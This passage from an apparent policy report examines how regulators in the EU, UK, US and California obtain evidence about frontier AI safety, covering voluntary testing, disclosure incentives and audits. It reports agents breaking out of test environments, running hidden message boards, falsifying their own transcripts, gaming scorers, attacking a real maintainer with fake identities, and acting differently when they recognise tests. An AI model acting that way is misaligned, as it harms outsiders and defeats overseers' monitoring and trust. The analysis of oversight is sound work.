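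There are better arguments that the Act applies. The simplest is that the exemption covers activity before a model goes on the market, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, describes it as a released product available in Europe. OpenAI could reply that the tested version had its filters switched off and was not the version customers used. That reply is fairly weak, at least for a company that has signed the Code of Practice, because the Code treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model.

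A second argument would also cover the unreleased model. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. This claim is bolder than the first, because if running an internal test placed a model on the market, the exemption for testing before market placement would apply to very little. The argument is stronger for a model that a company uses every day to write code or do research, since the company then gets much of the benefit of a finished product.

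The Commission could also focus on risk assessment. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this view because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. A company that already has a model with systemic risk on the market could therefore have to consider what might go wrong when it tests that model again. But Article 2(8) determines which activities the Act covers, so a company would argue that Article 55 does not apply to exempt research.

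Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by MLex, argues more broadly from the law's purpose that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent moves from a controlled environment to operating in the real world. This is a good reason to interpret unclear words narrowly, but it doesn't settle which words are unclear.

The case for applying the Act seems stronger for OpenAI, mainly because of Sol. Bastians and Herbosch also considered the incident reportable. The hardest case would be a break-in by a model that no customer had used and that its developer used only for tests. For Anthropic, much depends on whether each of the Claude models involved was already on sale in the EU.

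Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain its interpretation as soon as possible. He told MLex that case-by-case assessment "is not enough for legal certainty" and that lawmakers would need to update the Act if the exemption turned out to be broad. A company planning a risky test needs to know before the test whether the Act applies, rather than finding out in a later enforcement case.

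Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, is more pessimistic about the AI Office's tools in general. He told MLex that the Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that its power ultimately amounts to fines. His claim about restricting models goes too far, because Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But he has a point about fines, which are the main sanction against a provider that refuses.

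### What informal contact gave the AI Office

Informal contact gave the Commission information when it had no power to demand any. Officials knew about the July break-ins before the two companies announced them, and could start asking questions before 2 August. Informal contact is more valuable because of the dispute over whether the Act covers research. Officials can ask about an internal test informally without settling that dispute, while a company facing a fine over a formal request has a strong reason to argue in court that the Act doesn't cover the test.

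The Office still depended on what companies noticed and chose to tell it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, and outside researchers exposed the agents' activities on the wiki and RubyGems. However friendly its relationship with the Office, OpenAI could not have given early warning of something it had missed. OpenAI's leaders reportedly did know about the wiki case, but the company's close contact with the Office did not lead to prompt public disclosure. OpenAI may have told the Office privately.

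The Office also lost time. Eighty days passed between OpenAI's public admission on 21 July and the first reports of formal questions about the break-ins. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because the Commission's powers began only in August and officials had to read what the companies sent. But if the volunteered documents were inadequate, the Office could probably have found this out sooner by setting a short deadline and listing the missing items, either in an informal letter or at the start of a structured dialogue.

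The open letter that Uuk summarises makes the more basic criticism that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about things like computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, ultimately with fines or removal from the market. To establish that a sandbox is secure, somebody has to test it or examine good evidence from people who have, because informal talks and written replies cannot show this.

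These cases alone are a poor basis for judging informal dialogue, because outsiders rarely hear about exchanges that end quietly. Virkkunen's remark about providers that needed no request suggests that some exchanges satisfied the Office, but she gave no examples that would let anyone check whether it was right to be satisfied.

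## Voluntary testing exchanges in the United Kingdom and the United States

British and American officials learn about frontier models mainly by testing them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Neither is a regulator or can fine developers, who work with them voluntarily. Developers have still shown them unfinished safeguards and unprotected models, which goes beyond anything on public record for the AI Office.

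### The agreements and their legal position

In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. CAISI had also renegotiated the older agreements to match the commerce secretary's directives, so the terms can change with the administration.

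No statute sets out these duties, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, and more funding alone might not give CAISI the authority to do its job. An executive order in 2026 created a voluntary 30-day review window for the models most capable of cyber-attacks. The government gained no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Proposals in Congress to put government evaluators inside the labs had not become law by early December.

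CAISI's independence is also in doubt. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff had come to answer informally to a White House office as well.

AISI's access also depends on agreements with the major developers that CTech describes as voluntary, and no British law appears to let it demand access to a model. A private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would require the government to monitor and restrict possible precursors of superintelligent AI, but such bills rarely pass without government support.

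The two institutes differ more in what they publish. AISI regularly releases results about named models, while CAISI seems to have published only a small share of its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported doubts about whether CAISI could keep sharing findings with the public.

### When a company declines

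Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Citing the Financial Times, Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never bypassed the institute before, and that US testing organisations did receive the model. No legal consequence followed. The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with partners including Anthropic, and neither side has said the relationship is over, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

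Anthropic gave no public reason for the decision, but pressure from Washington is one possibility. Over the summer, the Trump administration had banned exports of an earlier generation of the model because the Commerce Department worried that users could bypass its safeguards. The administration later restored access. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners, which suggests the decision may not have been entirely Anthropic's.

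AISI did eventually get access to Mythos 5.1, which is among the models tested in its study *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), dated 23 October. But it had no access in the weeks before release, when a bad result can still delay a launch.

The export ban makes CAISI's testing less clearly voluntary. A US developer can refuse a CAISI test without breaking any law, but CAISI belongs to the same department that enforces export controls. There is no public evidence that CAISI's tests led to the ban. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) instead mentions that Amazon had raised safety issues about Anthropic with the Treasury secretary. Still, a company that has seen the government restrict a competitor's model has an extra reason to cooperate.

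### The joint safeguard tests of 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their safeguard testing with the two institutes, in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). UK AISI and NIST published only short notes referring readers to these posts, so most public information about the tests comes from the companies whose products were tested.

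| Exchange | Access | What the testers found | Time to fix | What stayed unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent, before and after release | Two new security flaws | One business day after the report | How long customers had been exposed |
| AISI and OpenAI, May to August 2025 | Prototype safeguards, models with some safeguards removed, the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models | Problems described in more than a dozen detailed reports | Not given | How many universal jailbreaks there were, and which still worked at launch |
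| Both institutes and Anthropic, about a year to September 2025 | Early filters, models with every level of protection, live filter scores | Several kinds of weakness, including universal jailbreaks | Not given | The number of weaknesses, and how long each lasted |

ChatGPT Agent operates a computer on the user's behalf. Under certain conditions, the two flaws could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first concluded that both flaws were useless to an attacker, but its team of cybersecurity and AI specialists kept working and eventually built an attack that succeeded about half the time. If an official had asked in writing after the first round of testing whether the product had exploitable flaws, an honest answer would have been no.

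AISI's work with OpenAI concerned biological misuse. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations for the testers as their results came in. OpenAI responded to AISI's reports by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining some filters. AISI's testing contributed to these changes even though OpenAI had other testing under way, including three campaigns that took more than 5,000 hours.

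OpenAI reports that AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Developing a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably get a real attacker banned. AISI could continue because OpenAI had switched off account bans for it. The favourable assessment therefore depends on the bans working and on attackers being unable to continue from new accounts, which the published description does not cover.

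Anthropic gave the institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect jailbreaks. It also supplied design documents and a list of known weaknesses, so the testers wouldn't waste time rediscovering them. The teams were in daily contact at critical times. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses the testers found, but one universal jailbreak led it to redesign the safeguards, because a patch would have left similar attacks possible. The testers had recently found another universal jailbreak with an automated system. Anthropic wrote only that it was using this second one to improve its safeguards, so it may not have been fixed when Anthropic's post appeared.

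No comparable account from 2026 seems to give both a safeguard weakness and the time its developer took to fix it. AISI has been much more open about what models can do. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement in multi-step attacks on simulated networks. By mid-May AISI had tested a newer version, which completed one of the institute's simulated networks in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

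AISI also publishes work on models' behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including an unreleased version of Claude, as research assistants in a simulated AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage of safety research but frequent refusals to help with it. Results like these are easier to publish than the results of safeguard tests, because an attacker can learn very little from them.

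### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, one of AISI's own tests went wrong. The institute was comparing two simulated networks and asked seven models to find protected data on them. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber filters, as it normally did to measure a model's full ability.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, although some actions had a limited effect outside the test.

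The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI told GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, and published its report on 4 August. The institute was frank about its mistakes:

- Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the test as it ran.
- The institute had not reconsidered open internet access as models improved.
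- Some task instructions were wrong and made the agent believe that it had to go beyond the intended limits.
- Nobody had told the agents not to deceive or target outsiders.

These faults don't fully explain what happened, since the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Outside experts disagreed on how much to blame the institute. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he too thought it needed purpose-built monitoring.

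This incident is a hard case for voluntary testing because both partners were partly responsible, and AISI could have blamed the model while Anthropic blamed the test. Anthropic's first statement, in August, leaned toward blaming the test. It said the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate" capable agents, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

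### Two accounts of the same events

AISI and Anthropic each published longer analyses on 23 October and agreed on the main facts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people or organisations. It also mentions the open internet access and disabled filters, but Anthropic now focused on its model's conduct, which it called "a severe form of dishonesty".

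Anthropic examined all nine runs. Järviniemi and colleagues studied only the most serious one in depth, but they also tested models from more than one company to see whether the problem was more widespread.

When a model runs out of room for the full history of a long task, it continues from a summary. In their main experiment, the researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. With about four added facts, the model usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with 16 added facts, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

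Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. If officials asked such a model about its intentions, its answers would be a poor guide to what it does during a long task. The study also found that Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. Such reasoning could mislead a monitor that reads it, because a harmful action would look like part of an exercise.

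The institute and the company disagree about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two explanations as improved training and awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that awareness accounts for part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5, which often reasoned that it might be in an alignment test and then held back. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the training explanation, though that doesn't make it wrong. The question matters to regulators because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test may not behave well with customers.

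AISI suspected that Mythos 5's safety training had worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but it couldn't check this because it didn't have detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

The two analyses were also not fully independent. The teams shared and discussed findings while they worked. A few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. This was sensible, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between two teams that had never spoken. AISI was also giving the transcripts to METR for a separate review, which should provide another check.

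### What California requires by law

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI signed in September 2025, relies on written reports instead of access to models. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using over 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, and a transparency report when they release a new frontier model.

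They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 explicitly covers internal use, while it is still disputed whether the EU's AI Act covers models that never leave the company. AISI and CAISI see such models only if a developer invites them to. But under SB 53, California receives a summary of an assessment that the company designed and carried out itself, and officials have no right to test the model. The public doesn't see the summaries because they are exempt from California's public-records law.

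OpenAI argues that testing the most advanced systems takes expertise, resources and access that no state can fully replicate, and it wants the federal government to lead (*OpenAI's Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). The company would also benefit from one set of rules instead of many, but it is right that a state office working from a summary can't do the kind of testing CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent.

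SB 53 would probably not have led to the disclosure of the July incident. It requires developers, not government testers, to report critical safety incidents. Apart from catastrophes, these are cases in which someone is hurt or a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. In July nobody was hurt, and Mythos 5 tried to deceive strangers, not its developer. AISI was not required to report the case but published it within a week.

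### What legal powers add, and what trust adds

The main advantage of a legal duty is that it still applies when a company would rather stop. Anthropic could leave AISI out of a launch without explanation, but a large developer that skips its reports to California risks a penalty. A legal duty also covers companies that never volunteered, and false statements have legal consequences.

Voluntary cooperation based on trust has produced better technical evidence so far. OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of its monitoring models, and Anthropic showed testers how its filters scored each attempt. A law could require this kind of access, but it would be hard to specify in advance every prototype or special configuration that might prove useful. The testing also worked because the engineers kept talking with the testers. When the engineers changed a safeguard, the testers attacked it again without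 either side having to begin a new legal procedure.

Trust has a drawback for the public, however, because an institute that depends on developers' invitations has a reason to avoid embarrassing them, even if nobody asks it to. AISI's October study is some evidence against this worry, since it was highly critical of Mythos 5 and came out less than two months after Anthropic had withheld the next model. The 2025 tests are less reassuring, because the institutes let the companies give most of the public account.

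The AI Office can use both approaches, but it is unclear whether engineers would share an unfinished filter as freely with an office whose parent institution can fine their employer.

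## What developers have reason to tell and to withhold

A company in a dialogue with a regulator has to decide which of its test results to mention. Economists have studied similar choices since the early 1980s, mostly for sellers who know more about a product than their customers do. They found that under certain conditions companies will voluntarily reveal even poor results, which is encouraging for regulators, but safety evidence only partly meets those conditions.

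### Why silence can give a company away

The argument comes from Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Suppose 100 providers have each tested a misuse filter, and their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A provider may show the AI Office its score or stay silent, but it can't lie.

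If every provider stays silent, the Office's best guess for each is the average, 50, so providers that scored above 50 do better by speaking. Once they have spoken, the Office knows that the silent ones are below 50 and lowers its guess to 25, so those between 25 and 50 speak too. This process, which economists call unravelling, lowers the guess to 12.5, then to about 6, and so on until only the worst provider has nothing to gain from speaking.

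The argument has four premises:

1. The Office knows that the provider has a result.
2. The Office can check the result, or can punish a false one so heavily that nobody lies.
3. Showing the result costs the provider nothing except the impression it makes.
4. The Office treats silence as bad news.

The Office can't always know that a result exists. It would notice if a Model Report included no biological tests, because the Code of Practice requires signatories to consider biological risk, but not if the report left out an experiment that an engineer tried one afternoon and never wrote up.

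Silence is also harder to interpret when some companies have nothing to disclose, a case that Ronald Dye analysed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose 25 of the 100 providers never ran the test and can't prove it. The 25 providers that scored below about 33 can then stay silent, because the Office can't tell them apart from the untested ones. These low scorers average about 17, and the untested filters would have averaged 50, so the Office's best guess for a silent provider is about 33. A provider that scored 20 therefore gains by saying nothing.

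The Office can remove some of this cover by asking every provider whether it ran a particular test. A provider that did must then produce the result, lie, or decline to answer, and declining looks much worse than it did before.

Checking a result can be difficult even for a tester with good access. When UK AISI measured how often models cheat in its own evaluations, it revised its automated monitor several times and compared the results with examples people had found by hand. It still treats its cheating rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases. An official who sees only a company's final score is much less able to check it.

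Disclosure can also help attackers or competitors, and confidentiality doesn't remove that risk entirely, so even a company with good test results may prefer to say little.

People are often less suspicious than the last premise requires. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the premise in laboratory experiments for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Participants who received no information tended to guess too generously about what was being withheld, and those with bad news took advantage by staying silent.

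California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, during an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of the "full universe of incidents". The state also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

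OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and would keep sharing information with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If they are accurate, the figure of 80 mattered a great deal because officials learned from it how much they had not seen.

### When nobody can check the answer

Some answers in a dialogue can't be checked, such as how confident an engineer is that a filter will hold. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found that such messages become vaguer as the interests of the speaker and the listener diverge.

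Suppose a filter's true strength is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the company wants the regulator to think it is 10 points stronger than it is. If the regulator believed exact numbers, a company whose filter had a strength of 60 would claim 70, so the regulator can't rely on them. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the most the company can credibly tell the regulator is whether the strength is below or above 30.

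The regulator takes the two messages to mean average strengths of 15 and 65. A company at 25 would like the regulator to believe 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it honestly gives the weaker message. If the company wanted to exaggerate by only 5 points, it could credibly use three grades, and if it wanted to exaggerate by 1 point, it could use seven. At 25 points or more, its messages would carry no information.

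A company may therefore use a phrase such as "robust safeguards" in good faith, since the regulator might not believe a more precise claim anyway. But a company that only wants to look as safe as possible has a larger conflict with the regulator than any in this example, and the regulator can learn very little from its unsupported assurances.

The theory may partly explain why companies were so open with AISI in 2025. AISI couldn't fine them, and both sides wanted the filters to work. AISI could also attack the filters itself, so it seldom had to rely on the companies' assurances. The AI Office's interests differ more from a provider's, so it has a stronger reason to ask for logs, dates and names that it can check later.

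### How likely must detection be?

The threat of a fine can discourage developers from withholding test results. A provider with a yearly turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to 3 percent of that, or €600 million. Suppose that withholding a bad result is worth €50 million to the company, perhaps because it avoids delaying a release, and that the company cares only about money.

If *p* is the chance that the Commission detects the omission and imposes the full fine, the expected fine is *p* × €600 million. The company does better by disclosing when the expected fine exceeds €50 million, which happens when *p* is above 50/600, or about 8.3 percent.

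A credible request for access to the model can raise *p* above that level. Suppose the Office has a 10 percent chance of discovering the omission from documents alone, but a 50 percent chance if it tests the model itself, finds the weakness and asks for the company's records. Suppose also that half of discovered omissions lead to the full fine.

| Chance of an access request | Chance of detection | Chance of detection and the full fine | Expected fine | Cheaper choice |
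|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 5% | €30 million | Withhold |
| 20% | 18% | 9% | €54 million | Disclose |
| 50% | 30% | 15% | €90 million | Disclose |

With these figures, about a one-in-six chance that the Office will ask for access is enough to change the decision. The Office doesn't have to test every model, but companies must believe it might test theirs. If they know its few technical staff are busy elsewhere, they may put the chance close to zero.

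The example probably overstates the deterrent in one respect, because maximum fines are rare. If the company expected a fine of €60 million instead of €600 million, the chance of being detected and fined would have to exceed 83 percent to deter it. A €40 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. If the result could delay a release worth more than €600 million, even the maximum fine would be too small. The Commission would also need a legal basis for the fine, and silence in a dialogue probably isn't one.

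The calculation omits other risks of secrecy. The company could lose customers, face lawsuits or have to take its model off the market. Its engineers may refuse to hide a dangerous result because they think hiding it is wrong, and any of them could report it through the Commission's whistleblower channel. If 20 people know about the result and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 18 percent, even if the Office never looks. A company that wants to hide a result therefore has a reason to tell as few of its staff as possible, which creates a separate safety problem.

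### Withholding and not knowing

A fine can't persuade a company to disclose something that it hasn't recognised. In the Hugging Face case, different people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem well before the break-in in July 2026. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives this sequence:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using such boards in June |
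| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents using a message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal software store | OpenAI rebuilt the store, and cyber tests resumed two days later |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to Hugging Face passwords and tokens among the agents' files | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and made the incident public on 21 July |

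OpenAI wrote that in early July the board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". If an official had asked those leaders on 6 July whether agents were secretly communicating, they could honestly have said no, even though the team that saw the board in May could have said yes. What officials learn from a dialogue therefore depends heavily on who attends.

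OpenAI has an obvious interest in presenting this as a failure to connect warnings. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) makes the more serious allegation that the company "knowingly" developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Its account shows that people had the warnings, but it can't establish how much their managers understood.

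OpenAI had assumed at least one important fact without establishing it. In a letter published by the Iowa Department of Justice (2026), state attorneys general wrote that the company had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment was actually isolated. In a dialogue before July, OpenAI's engineers could have sincerely described the environment as secure, so an official would have learned more by asking when someone had last tried to break out of it than by asking whether it was secure.

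Anthropic had a similar problem with its own incidents. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found the three break-ins that it disclosed in July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity.

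The July count of three cases was incomplete, but Anthropic's account suggests that the cause was a poor search, not concealment. METR's request helped uncover a fourth case that no one had suspected existed. Regulators can also bring about such discoveries by asking for complete sets of records, because someone then has to assemble them.

A statement can also be true but too narrow to tell an official much. OpenAI wrote in a July update to *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. Its August report added that an internal model from the same family as its next model, Astra, had regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Both statements can be true, and OpenAI may still have been working out what had happened when it wrote the July update. But an official who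 asked only about Hugging Face could have missed the second incident.

### What METR found that OpenAI's account left out

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account of the same incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

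The investigators' first problem was incomplete evidence. OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for known signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' board and looked in the set for the transcripts that had produced them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, but only three of those could be matched. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the set contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

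OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler, broader search, some of which the investigators already had. The final collection covered a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board. Using it, the investigators found that agents had falsified some of their records, so that a transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. These cases were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones.

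That finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. The two teams may mean different logs, or OpenAI may not have counted small experiments. Either way, an official who had only OpenAI's report would have had little reason to ask whether the records were reliable.

The two reports also explain the attack differently. OpenAI describes agents trying to find or steal the answers to their tests. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The difference matters because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

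The investigation was independent only within limits OpenAI had agreed to. The company set the dates and could remove any non-public information from the published text. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its response or the training that had led to the behaviour. The investigators wrote that, apart from redactions they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

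They also disclosed an incentive of their own, because they worried that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. This worry influenced some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating the text, but they stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI for its "extremely restrictive terms" and called for access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

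METR says a thorough investigation needs much more than OpenAI allowed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's requirements, which include complete transcripts, staff interviews, searches of training data and the ability to run every model involved. In August the investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, so they could read what it had done but not test what it would do in slightly different circumstances.

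### When the model recognises a test

Even a company that shares every result may give a regulator the wrong picture, because models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic has used tools that read its models' internal activity to measure how often this recognition affects their choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports an effect in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32 percent of those for the earlier Opus 5.

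The same article criticises Anthropic for publishing little or nothing on whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much. Anthropic volunteered an uncomfortable number, as disclosure theory would predict. A comparison of the model's behaviour with and without the awareness would be more useful to a regulator, but it is unclear whether Anthropic has one. Before assuming that Anthropic withheld the result, an official should ask whether it ran the comparison.

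A company could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss bad behaviour by arguing that the model thought it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Monitoring a model's reasoning can help, but is becoming less reliable. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might change. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute had expected.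 A developer that relies on reading its models' reasoning may therefore know less about them than it did a year ago, however open it is.

### What a dialogue can bring out

These limits affect some questions much more than others.

| What the regulator wants to know | How well a dialogue reveals it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Why the company made a decision | Well | Officials can question the reasoning and compare it with records from the time |
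| What the company plans to do | Well | Officials can ask for dates and check later whether the company kept to them |
| Who decides | Well | Officials can put the same question to several people |
| Which tests the company has run | Partly | Direct questions help, but officials may not know what to ask about |
| How strong a safeguard is | Poorly | The answer depends on attacks, not descriptions |
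| How the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test | Poorly | The company may not know either |
| What the company has not looked for | Not at all | Nobody in the room has the information |

The poor grade for safeguards reflects how widely they vary. The British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* notes that testers could bypass every system's safeguards in some way, but that protection varied between companies. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The developers of both generations might have called their safeguards strong, and testers had to attack the models to find the difference.

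Officials can partly get around the problem in the last row of the table by asking where the company has not looked. In July, for example, Anthropic could have told them how many transcripts it had searched and how it had chosen them. That would not have revealed the fourth break-in, but it would have helped officials judge how easily the search could have missed one.

Conversation can probably also reveal things that documents can't. Engineers have doubts they never write down, especially in a report that lawyers will review. An engineer may admit in conversation that a test ended because the release was due, or that a good result looked suspicious. Even a long pause before an answer can help an official decide what to ask next.

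METR's interviews at OpenAI support this. Almost all of the investigators' transcripts dated from 7 July onwards, but several researchers told them the models had been improvising message boards since at least May. One researcher suggested that training agents to collaborate might have caused the behaviour. The investigators had no mandate to pursue that idea, but OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in its own report.

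A remark like that is a lead that someone still has to investigate. Officials are also unlikely to hear it if only lawyers and senior managers attend, or if engineers think they will lose their jobs for voicing an honest doubt. The AI Office could ask for the people who ran the tests to be present, and make clear that it will not treat expressing uncertainty as admitting fault. It would then have to keep that promise when the uncertainty turned out to be justified.

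## How dialogues compare with formal audits and model evaluations

When an engineer tells officials that a safeguard works, someone still has to verify the claim. The AI Office can do this through a request for information or an official evaluation. The AI Act does not let it order a provider to hire an auditor, but a provider can commission an audit itself, offer one as a commitment, or be required to undergo one by another law. Illinois, for example, will require yearly audits from 2028.

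### The parts of an audit

An audit has five parts:

- **Criteria.** The auditor measures the company against stated requirements, such as a rule that every customer version of a model must have a misuse filter.
- **Independence.** The auditor has nothing to gain from a particular result.
- **Evidence.** The auditor collects or checks records, tests and interviews instead of relying on the company's word.
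- **Conclusion.** The auditor gives a reasoned answer on whether the company meets the criteria.
- **Level of assurance.** The auditor states how much confidence the work supports.

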